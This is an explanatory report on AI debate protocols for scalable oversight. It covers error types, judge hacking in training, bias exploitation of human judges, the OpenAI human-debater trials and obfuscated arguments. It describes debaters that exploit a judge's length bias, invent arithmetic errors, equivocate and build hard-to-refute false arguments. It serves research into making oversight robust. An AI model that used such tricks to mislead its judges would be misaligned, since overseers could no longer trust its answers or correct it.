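# Accidental and Strategic Errors in AI Debate Protocols

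## Debate protocols and the kinds of error they face

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and developers can use that verdict as the reward when they train the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Later protocols have different rules, but in most of them the debaters still do the hard work and the judge settles a small question at the end.

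Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe as the problem of supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Much current training depends on people grading or comparing a model's outputs, which works less and less well as the outputs grow. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subpopulations and then write up the most surprising one, and even an expert who read the finished paper could easily miss that it had done this.

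Any debate about a project of that size will contain some wrong answers. The harm they do depends partly on how many there are, and at least as much on whether anything steered them to where they matter.

### How a recursive debate works

Irving and colleagues illustrate the basic move with prime numbers. Suppose Alice, the debater who defends an answer, states the exact number of primes below a very large number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, the debater who challenges her, points to a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty splits.

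Recursive debate applies the same move to claims in general. Alice breaks her claim into *q* subclaims and says which of them are true. An aggregation rule, agreed on beforehand, determines the answer to the claim from the answers to its subclaims. Bob picks a subclaim to dispute, Alice breaks that one into *q* smaller subclaims, and so on for *d* rounds, until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge. All the subclaims that could come up form a tree of width *q* and depth *d*, with *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. With 99 subclaims per claim and three rounds, the tree has 970,299 leaves. A single debate follows one path down the tree, and the judge sees only the leaf it reaches. Theorists usually model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, and they count how many times a protocol has to consult it.

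The simplest aggregation rule is that every subclaim must be true, as in a mathematical proof, where one wrong step invalidates the proof. Li and colleagues are more interested in looser rules. In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept this if a majority of the published papers in the area support it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

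Li and colleagues require an aggregation rule to return the right answer when all the answers fed into it are right. The requirement doesn't specify what the rule returns when one of them is wrong, and this gap causes most of the difficulties with error. The requirement does imply that if Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, and her answers to the subclaims produce that answer under the rule, then at least one of those answers is also wrong. The same holds at each level below. If her answer at the top is wrong, there is therefore a chain of wrong answers down to some leaf, and Bob wins if he can follow that chain until the judge sees the leaf.

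Theorists ask two things of such a protocol. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest debater with a correct answer can win: if Alice's claim is true, she has a way of defending it that works whatever Bob does. Soundness is the guarantee that a debater with a wrong answer can be beaten: if the claim is false, Bob has a way of exposing it that works whatever Alice does, at least with high probability. (Some protocols promise something weaker, for instance that soundness holds only on average over many questions.)

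In both definitions, "can" means that a winning strategy exists, whether or not training finds it. A debater with limited computing power must also be able to carry out the strategy. Bob may know that Alice's tree contains a flaw but have no feasible way to find it. Researchers call this situation an obfuscated argument.

### Who can be wrong

If Alice is dishonest, her lie enters the tree through a false subclaim. But an honest Alice with a true top-level claim can also get a subclaim wrong, and if Bob notices, he can direct the debate to that subclaim and win. This is a failure of completeness because Alice loses even though her top-level claim is true.

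Bob can err by challenging a true subclaim, which leaves a false claim unrefuted. In some protocols, he has a different role. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has Bob assign each subclaim a probability of being true, so his errors there are bad estimates.

The judge can be wrong at the leaf, and a protocol that asks the judge only one question has no other answer to check a wrong one against. Suppose the judge would answer 1% of the 970,299 leaves incorrectly, or about 9,700. If the path through the tree is unrelated to where these bad leaves are, the debate ends on one about 1% of the time. But if a debater has learned which branches lead toward them, the 1% error rate is a poor guide to how often the debate will end on a bad leaf.

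So one needs to know both who made an error and how it came to be where it is. Errors fall into three kinds according to how they got there.

An *accidental* error is a wrong answer whose location in the debate does not depend on its effect on the outcome. For example, the judge might misread a sentence, or Alice might make a mistake in a calculation, and the same error could just as easily have occurred where it would do no harm.

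A *systematic* error is a wrong answer that the judge gives repeatedly on the same kind of question. Judges' mistakes often have a pattern. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguished endorsing a wrong answer from rejecting a right one. Endorsing wrong answers made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of their 20 experimental settings. The exceptions included a weak pair of models whose errors were split much more evenly between the two types.

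A *strategic* error is a wrong answer that a debater introduces, or steers the debate towards, because it changes the outcome. Alice might put her one false subclaim where Bob is least likely to look. Either debater might lead the argument to a question that the judge reliably gets wrong.

The usual remedy for accidental error is repetition. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time, independently each time, the majority of nine answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and more answers reduce that further. Repetition doesn't correct an error that recurs every time. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, enough sampling can overcome noise, but a protocol can avoid systematic error only by asking different questions. Extra judges don't help either if they share the mistake. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of a single AI model, most of them primed with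 the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the majority's error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no difference.

### How training to win exploits a judge's mistakes

The damage from a judge's systematic error is limited by how often the error happens to occur, until someone starts exploiting it. Training debaters to win encourages this by rewarding arguments that exploit the error.

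Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, has a model try many responses and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. In debate, the reward is the judge's verdict. If the judge tends to believe long answers, long answers win a little more often than they should, training makes them more common, and after enough rounds the debater produces them whether or not it has a good case. Researchers call the result judge hacking. It can happen without the debater knowing that the judge has a weakness or intending to mislead anyone.

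Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw this happen at Google DeepMind. They trained one model to play both parts on mathematics problems. It wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob, and a fixed, weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice did not get. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

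Debate did much better in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, which limited the critique to 150 words or fewer. It resisted judge hacking for much longer than training a single model against the same judge did. Even so, they think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players somehow.

The findings about instructions bear more directly on intent. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he criticised small ambiguities in the wording of problems just as much as a Bob whose prompt told him to attack. The reward had overridden the instruction. It could also override an instruction to be wrong. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training brought her back to solving the problems correctly,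 presumably because that was the easier way to win. But a misleading Bob in front of a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge still believed.

In the definition of a strategic error, "because" refers to a cause, and a reward that selects for a behaviour is a cause whether or not there is a plan behind it. A wrong answer that became common in training because it won debates is therefore a strategic error, even if the debater would have promised to be fair if asked in advance.

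People seem to have weaknesses of the same sort as the AI judge in Google DeepMind's evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then reworked one side's speeches to exploit a familiar bias, for example by adding needless jargon. Among 369 human judges, the reworking moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They applied it equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the gain did not depend on being right. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any single bias. It also used only reworked debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is not the effect of a typical rhetorical trick, although training similarly selects for tricks that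 work.

### Two measures of how fragile an argument is

Suppose an argument's conclusion follows from the correct answers to a fixed set of subclaims. One way to measure its fragility to accidental errors is to introduce errors at random, at some rate per answer, and measure how often the conclusion flips. For strategic errors, we can instead let an opponent choose which answers are wrong and find the smallest number of errors that flips the conclusion.

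An example with 99 subclaims shows how much the two can differ. The number 99 comes from an example in Li and colleagues, but the calculation is original to this report. It assumes that errors are independent and that each error changes a "true" to a "false" or the reverse.

Suppose a conclusion holds only if all 99 of its subclaims are true, and all of them are. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every answer is right is 0.99<sup>99</sup>, or about 37%, so the conclusion flips about 63% of the time. The argument is also fragile against an opponent who chooses where errors occur, because one error in any of the 99 answers is enough to flip the conclusion.

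Now suppose the conclusion holds whenever a majority of the 99 subclaims, meaning at least 50, are true. If 66 are true, an opponent needs to change at least 17 of those answers to false to flip the conclusion. Seventeen such errors are always enough because they leave only 49 true answers.

Seventeen errors in 99 answers is a rate of about 17%. If each answer is wrong at random with that probability, each of the 66 true subclaims is answered "true" with probability 0.83, and each of the 33 false ones with probability 0.17. The total number of "true" answers is then the sum of two binomial counts, with a mean of 60.4 and a standard deviation of about 3.7. It is 49 or lower about 0.2% of the time.

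The same error rate therefore overturns the conclusion about once in 500 tries when the errors fall at random, and every time when someone chooses where they fall. Random errors mostly cancel out. If exactly 17 of them are scattered over the 99 answers, on average about 11 hit true subclaims and 6 hit false ones, a net loss of only about six votes. To flip the conclusion, all 17 would have to hit true subclaims, which happens about once in 2,200 tries.

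A protocol that tolerates random errors therefore may not tolerate deliberately chosen ones. The converse holds up to a point, because if no set of 16 errors can flip the conclusion, then 16 accidental errors can't flip it either.

The second argument is robust partly because of the majority rule, but much of its robustness comes from the margin. If only 50 of the 99 subclaims were true, then under the same rule one chosen error would flip the conclusion, and random errors at a rate of 1% would flip it about 27% of the time. Protocol designers therefore look at the particular answers Alice gives as well as her aggregation rule. Some also use fractional block sensitivity, which measures how well a set of errors that flips the conclusion can be hidden from someone who checks only a sample of subclaims.

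The gap widens with depth. If every claim in the three-level tree with 970,299 leaves has the same comfortable margin, flipping a claim takes 17 errors among its 99 subclaims. To overturn the top claim, an opponent needs 17 wrong answers on the level below, each of which needs 17 on the next level, and each of those needs 17 wrong leaves. The total is 17<sup>3</sup>, or 4,913 well-placed errors, in about 0.5% of the leaves. Random errors at that rate would almost never overturn even a single claim on the level above the leaves.

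## The first debate game and the trials with human debaters

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has looser rules than recursive debate. Both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because the debaters should have learned to give answers they can defend.

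Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists all the considerations. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice abandoned Alaska for Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

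Debates can be short because they follow one line of argument. But if the judge wrongly believes a statement on that line, true statements on other lines can't outweigh it, since they never come up.

To find out how much such a game could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice may hand it a solution to check, it can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify (the class NP). A reply from Bob extends its reach again. Alice now wins on question *q* if she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y* Bob could make:

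∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula. With polynomially many statements, the debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem. An amateur can't say which opening move in Go is best, but can watch two very strong players finish the game and count the score.

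The theorem assumes optimal play, in which Alice finds a winning *x* whenever one exists and Bob finds a refuting *y* whenever one exists. No real computer can do this for every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power and described the result as an analogy. They also modelled the judge as limited but error-free, and listed both assumptions among the simplifications that better theory should remove.

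### How little the judge has to check

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question about an *n*-bit input is the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript combined, that the judge can read while still letting the honest debater force the right verdict on every input. The transcript can be any length, because the measure counts only the bits the judge reads.

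Suppose a circuit of *s* gates computes the answer, with each gate combining two bits into one. Alice claims that the answer is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her calculation or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has correctly written a 1 at the final gate, which contradicts her claim, he names that gate. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) bits, and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, which take three more. The debate query complexity is therefore at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3, or about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

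The same trick works on the judge. A problem in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length that a polynomial-sized circuit can judge. The new judge has Alice write out the circuit's computation gate by gate and Bob point to one gate, instead of running the circuit itself. The logarithm of a polynomial in *n* is at most a constant times log *n*, so O(log *n*) queries are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse, so the functions that debate can decide with O(log *n*) queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the length of the input.

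The judge can't use far fewer queries. Across all possible inputs, a judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can read fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> different positions, so a question that depends on all *n* input bits needs at least about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, which matches this minimum. Harder problems can require more, since O(log *n*) omits a constant factor. If the circuit for that input had *n*<sup>2</sup> gates, for instance, their bound would be 43 queries.

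Both numbers are tiny, and Bob uses nearly all of the bits to direct the judge to a gate. The judge then checks only that gate. This is very efficient if the judge never errs, as the definition requires, but with a judge who can err, the verdict is only as reliable as that one check.

An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Alice has a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each step, independently of the others. If a dishonest Bob picks a step blindly, he wins 0.1% of the time. If he knows which steps the judge would wrongly reject, he wins whenever there is at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With 10,000 steps, the blind Bob still wins 0.1% of the time, but the informed Bob wins more than 99.99% of the time. To limit the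 informed Bob to a 1% chance of winning in the 1,000-step argument, the judge's error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Alice can do the same when her conclusion is false. If the judge wrongly approves false steps at the same 0.1% rate, and Alice can choose which step is false, then in 63% of debates she can choose one that the judge will wrongly approve.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are systematic. If they were random and independent at each reading, Bob would be back to 0.1%.

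### What the 2018 paper found and feared about judges

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment that shows a debater finding a judge's weaknesses. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen inked pixels. Alone, it got 59.4% of the digits right. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge chose between the two digits. Both players used a search algorithm with full access to the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

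Some of that gain came from making the liar name a digit before play began. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits with little pattern, while the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. Liars found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink, which stopped the honest player from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The judge was wrong much less often with debate, but the remaining errors were ones a liar had selected.

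Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias in human judges, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Bob's rebuttal of a popular falsehood might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, changing the instructions, training judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge at all. They also expected the best debaters to try to reduce or amplify the judge's biases, which would help if reducing bias is easier and hurt otherwise. They thought debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and left it to experiments to determine whether people are above it.

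They also described a case where the judge can check any step correctly and still be misled. Suppose Alice reports the result of a simulation in which every step includes some randomness. She can choose the random part of each step so that the step looks plausible by itself but the final outcome is extremely improbable, as someone could report a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads. Bob can't object to any single step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

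### The trials with human debaters

A team at OpenAI tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the first round of this work in *Writeup* (2020). They compared the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which rewards lazy or wrong answers. They hoped that a second physicist, paid to find fault with the first, would fix the incentive.

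The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics and confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, ignoring the tiny weight of the air. The debaters understood the physics and stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse answer.

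Early judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and knew little physics. The debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one side's explanation. But the workers rushed. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

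The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. Team members mostly tried out rules on one another, looked for ways to cheat, and changed the rules when they found one. This found failures quickly, but it makes the trials better evidence of which tricks can work than of how often they would work on a typical judge.

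The first trick dishonest debaters used was evasion. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, stalled, and asked a question in return. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Sometimes the dishonest debater set the framework for the whole problem and could then make claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

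The team responded by structuring the debate much more like the recursive tree. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, so neither had the advantage of going last. Each then objected to parts of the other's argument. The next round covered only one disputed objection, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

This stopped some of the evasion, but it made ambiguity more useful to dishonest debaters. In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but this doesn't show that the water level rises. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would raise the level, but the iceberg doesn't displace more water. The debater used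 whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. Since each round dealt with only one part, the judge never saw the two meanings side by side.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of Alice whenever she makes a statement, and Bob can later question the copy about what she meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob has since attacked. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, Bob attacks the inference, and if it says that the air counts too, he attacks the claim. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Alice therefore has to commit to a meaning before she knows where Bob will attack, so she loses an advantage like the one the liar in the digit game had when he could wait.

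Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed substitutes. In one, whenever a clarification surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement, settled its meaning, and replayed the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same name for their gate-by-gate procedure, in which Alice also commits to a whole calculation before Bob chooses where to attack.) But this requires Bob to predict what Alice's copies will answer. The game also rewards Alice for being unpredictable to Bob while staying consistent with her own copies, and Barnes and colleagues suspected that it has no equilibrium for training to converge to.

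Someone also has to decide which part of the argument to pursue. Barnes said in an interview on an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2021) that a judge who chose would only be guessing, whereas the debaters know which of the alleged mistakes is real. But if debaters could choose without penalty, a dishonest one could keep steering the debate to irrelevant questions and force a draw. So the team deducted a small part of the debater's score for each choice. An honest Bob loses a few points before he reaches the flaw and recovers them by winning, while a dishonest Bob keeps losing points and never finds a flaw.

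The team also changed how probabilities were judged. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever came closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore moved to a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so they do worse on average.

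These rules do a lot to expose a debater whose mistake the opponent can find, but much less when the opponent can't find it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The team encountered the problem in a debate about two pipes squirting water, in which Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the water from both pipes would travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where it went wrong.

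By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument like this one for every physics question they had been studying (*Debate update*). Such an argument is invalid because of a few bad steps, but it has too many steps to search, and neither debater knows which ones are bad. If Bob is honest, he can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being false.

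The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large, unpublished primes. Alice, who is dishonest, claims that the number has no prime factors other than itself. Bob knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

Alice picks some number *X* and makes two claims: that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and that it has none above *X*. Bob knows that at least one of these must be false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could use the false claims to narrow the range until he found a factor.

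So Bob has to guess, and Alice splits the interval he picks in two. Only the smaller factor matters, and it must lie below the square root of the number. If Alice always splits so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, the chance that Bob still has the interval containing it after 20 guesses is about one in a million, and getting down to a single number by halving would take roughly 1,000 guesses. Once he guesses wrong, his interval contains no factor. Every claim Alice makes from then on is true, so a judge who never makes a mistake will rule in her favour.

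The trick doesn't need large primes. Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks an unrelated statement *A* that is true with probability 50% as far as either debater knows, and asserts two things:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these prove *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. If Bob challenges the first, Alice picks another unknown statement *B* and asserts that *B* implies *A*, and that "*B* implies *A*" implies *A*. If *A* is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on *B*. The same move works if Bob challenges the second. Every round doubles the number of claims at the bottom of the tree and leaves exactly one of them false, so one claim in 1,024 is false after ten rounds, and about one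 in a million after twenty. The physics version is similar but less exact. Alice keeps choosing subclaims that would probably be true if her answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

Barnes and colleagues had considered a numerical version of the same problem, in which debaters can count exactly in small blocks but can only estimate over a long range. Alice slightly overstates the total and divides the excess evenly each time she splits the range. By the time the debate reaches a block small enough to count, her figure for that block is probably right. For example, if 8 of 1,024 blocks end up with a wrong figure and Bob has to guess at every split, he will find one of them less than 1% of the time.

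### Why an obfuscated flaw is worse than a slip

If Alice makes an ordinary mistake in a calculation that Bob understands, he can work out the right value at each level and follow the wrong values down to the mistake. An obfuscated argument also has a chain of wrong answers from the top claim to some leaf, but Alice chose the subclaims so that Bob can't follow it.

Checking a sample doesn't help much either. If one leaf in about a million is false, a spot check of 1,000 leaves finds it about 0.1% of the time. A million-leaf argument for a true conclusion, with one accidental error, would pass the same check just as easily, and it should. The two arguments have the same error rate, but Alice's conclusion depends on the false leaf.

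Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't reveal it. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works, to make deliberate lies easy to discover. Here Bob could read all of Alice's activations and learn only that she doesn't believe her conclusion, which he already knew. Cross-examination fails for a similar reason, since Alice can answer every question about her meaning clearly and consistently. The charge for choosing where to go next even works against Bob, who incurs it each round and rarely finds the flaw that would recover his losses.

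Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere doesn't solve the problem, because he could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob's evidence is a proof that the test for composite numbers is reliable, and Alice can make the same complaint about it, saying that one of its steps must be wrong although she can't tell which. If the judge accepts such complaints, honest debaters lose with true claims, which is a failure of completeness, but if the judge rejects them, obfuscated arguments win, which is a failure of soundness.

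Barnes and Christiano saw this as the core of the problem. If obfuscated arguments looked different from honest ones, judges could learn to distrust them. In the RSA-2048 case they do look different, and Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob's proof is fairly short, and he can point out that a real mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find a mistake is therefore some evidence that the proof is correct, but Bob's failure to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists.

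Barnes and Christiano found no such sign in the physics debates. Alice's argument isn't the real reason for her belief, but that doesn't distinguish her from an honest expert, who often reaches an answer by intuition or a shortcut and then has to build a different, longer argument that a layperson can follow. Length doesn't distinguish them either. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. An error in any one of many claims could have made the whole argument fail. At the leaves, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

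A reader of their post asked whether the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the natural next step, but she was concerned that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems and sensing that one approach will get messy, and that debate is poor at justifying this kind of knowledge. Another reader proposed that each debater write out their full argument at the start so that the opponent could quote from it. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, and the original hope was to settle questions whose full arguments are far too long.

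In an interview with Filan a few months later, Barnes said that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. They had constructed a number of these arguments and judged that someone with practice could become good at making them. She added that an argument about mechanics might strike her as a bit fishy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The logical construction doesn't depend on this evidence. It shows that such arguments exist, but not how often a debater could make one that looks natural.

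Barnes and Christiano still concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust a long argument only when following branches at random would be likely to turn up a flaw. That could be because the argument is small compared with the computation available during training, or because it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless many of its steps are wrong. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol that Li and colleagues designed to reject overly sensitive arguments are both attempts to make use of robustness.

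## Debate when the judge's answers are noisy

A flaw can stay hidden only if the honest debater can't work through the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024; first version November 2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols for arguments short enough to work through and dropped the 2018 assumption that the judge never errs.

### Efficient debaters and an efficient judge

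"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge are efficient. If solving a problem takes *T* steps when there is nobody to convince, the honest debater can win with work roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge must answer doesn't grow with *T*. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, the honest debater might have to search through every possible solution.

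The debaters argue about the outcome of a procedure, which can be a list of instructions in plain English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Some steps are mechanical, like calculating an average, while others need human judgment, like deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. At the steps that need judgment, the debaters predict what people would answer, and only the judge asks actual people.

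If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the rules of the circuit debate described earlier would work here, with steps in place of gates. Alice would include her predictions of the human answers, and the judge would need at most one question to check the step that Bob names. Bob could always find any mistake by carrying out the whole procedure himself and comparing his results with Alice's.

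However, Alice has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. This can be a severe restriction, as the follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, because an AI system may solve a problem with shortcuts it learned in training, and the version that people can check may be far longer. If each of a million AI steps expanded into a million checkable ones, Alice would have to write a trillion steps. She could avoid most of that work by writing out only the branches that Bob disputes, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues therefore describe doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems.

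### Playing out a debate with a random judge

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the judge's answer as that of a randomly chosen person. Each question then has some probability of getting a "yes", and asking it again gives an independent answer. Because the procedure's outcome is also random, Alice's claim counts as true if the procedure, run with real people, would return "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, and as false if it would return "yes" less than one-third of the time.

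The rules of the circuit debate break down here. If 75% of people would say that a study has a flaw, Bob can't fault Alice for writing either "yes" or "no", and she could pick whichever answer helps her at every such question. This is the trick with the thousand coin tosses, which the 2018 paper left open. The protocol for a random judge prevents it by having Alice state probabilities and leaving the answers to chance. At each step:

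1. Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes", given the steps so far. For a mechanical step, the right probability is 0% or 100%.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the answer is "yes", and otherwise it is "no".
3. Bob either lets the debate go on to the next step or stops it and disputes Alice's probability.
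4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to many people. Bob wins if the share who say "yes" is too far from Alice's probability, and Alice wins if it is close enough.

If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

Suppose Alice states 75% and the two numbers are 0.70 and 0.55. Their sum is 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". If either debater picks uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the draw alone. But each must pick without seeing the other's number. If Alice knew that Bob had picked 0.55, she could pick 0.35 and change the answer to "no". The protocol therefore gets the numbers from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate, which is a form of cross-examination.

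### Why small misstatements don't add up

The judge can measure a share of "yes" answers only approximately, so the protocol has to let small misstatements pass. In a long argument, Alice could shade thousands of probabilities in her favour, each by too little for Bob to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only procedures in which such changes have a limited effect. They call a procedure *M* *K-Lipschitz* for a judge *O* if, for every other judge *O*′ and every input *x*,

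|P[*M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*<sup>*O*′</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · max<sub>*z*</sub> |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

Here *O*(*z*) is the judge's answer to question *z*, *M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) is the procedure's outcome with that judge, and 1 means "yes". If each answer's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of a "yes" verdict changes by less than *K* times that amount.

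*K* is about 1 for a procedure that asks one randomly chosen member of a population and reports the answer, because shifting everyone's probability of saying "yes" by one percentage point shifts the probability of a "yes" outcome by one point. The opposite extreme is a procedure that asks everyone and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If 1,000 people would all answer with certainty and Alice misstates each probability by 1/600, the outcome would be wrong about 48% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a statistic is almost meaningless, because one person's error can flip it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) contains a similar argument, that a result isn't very meaningful if a few human answers can change it.

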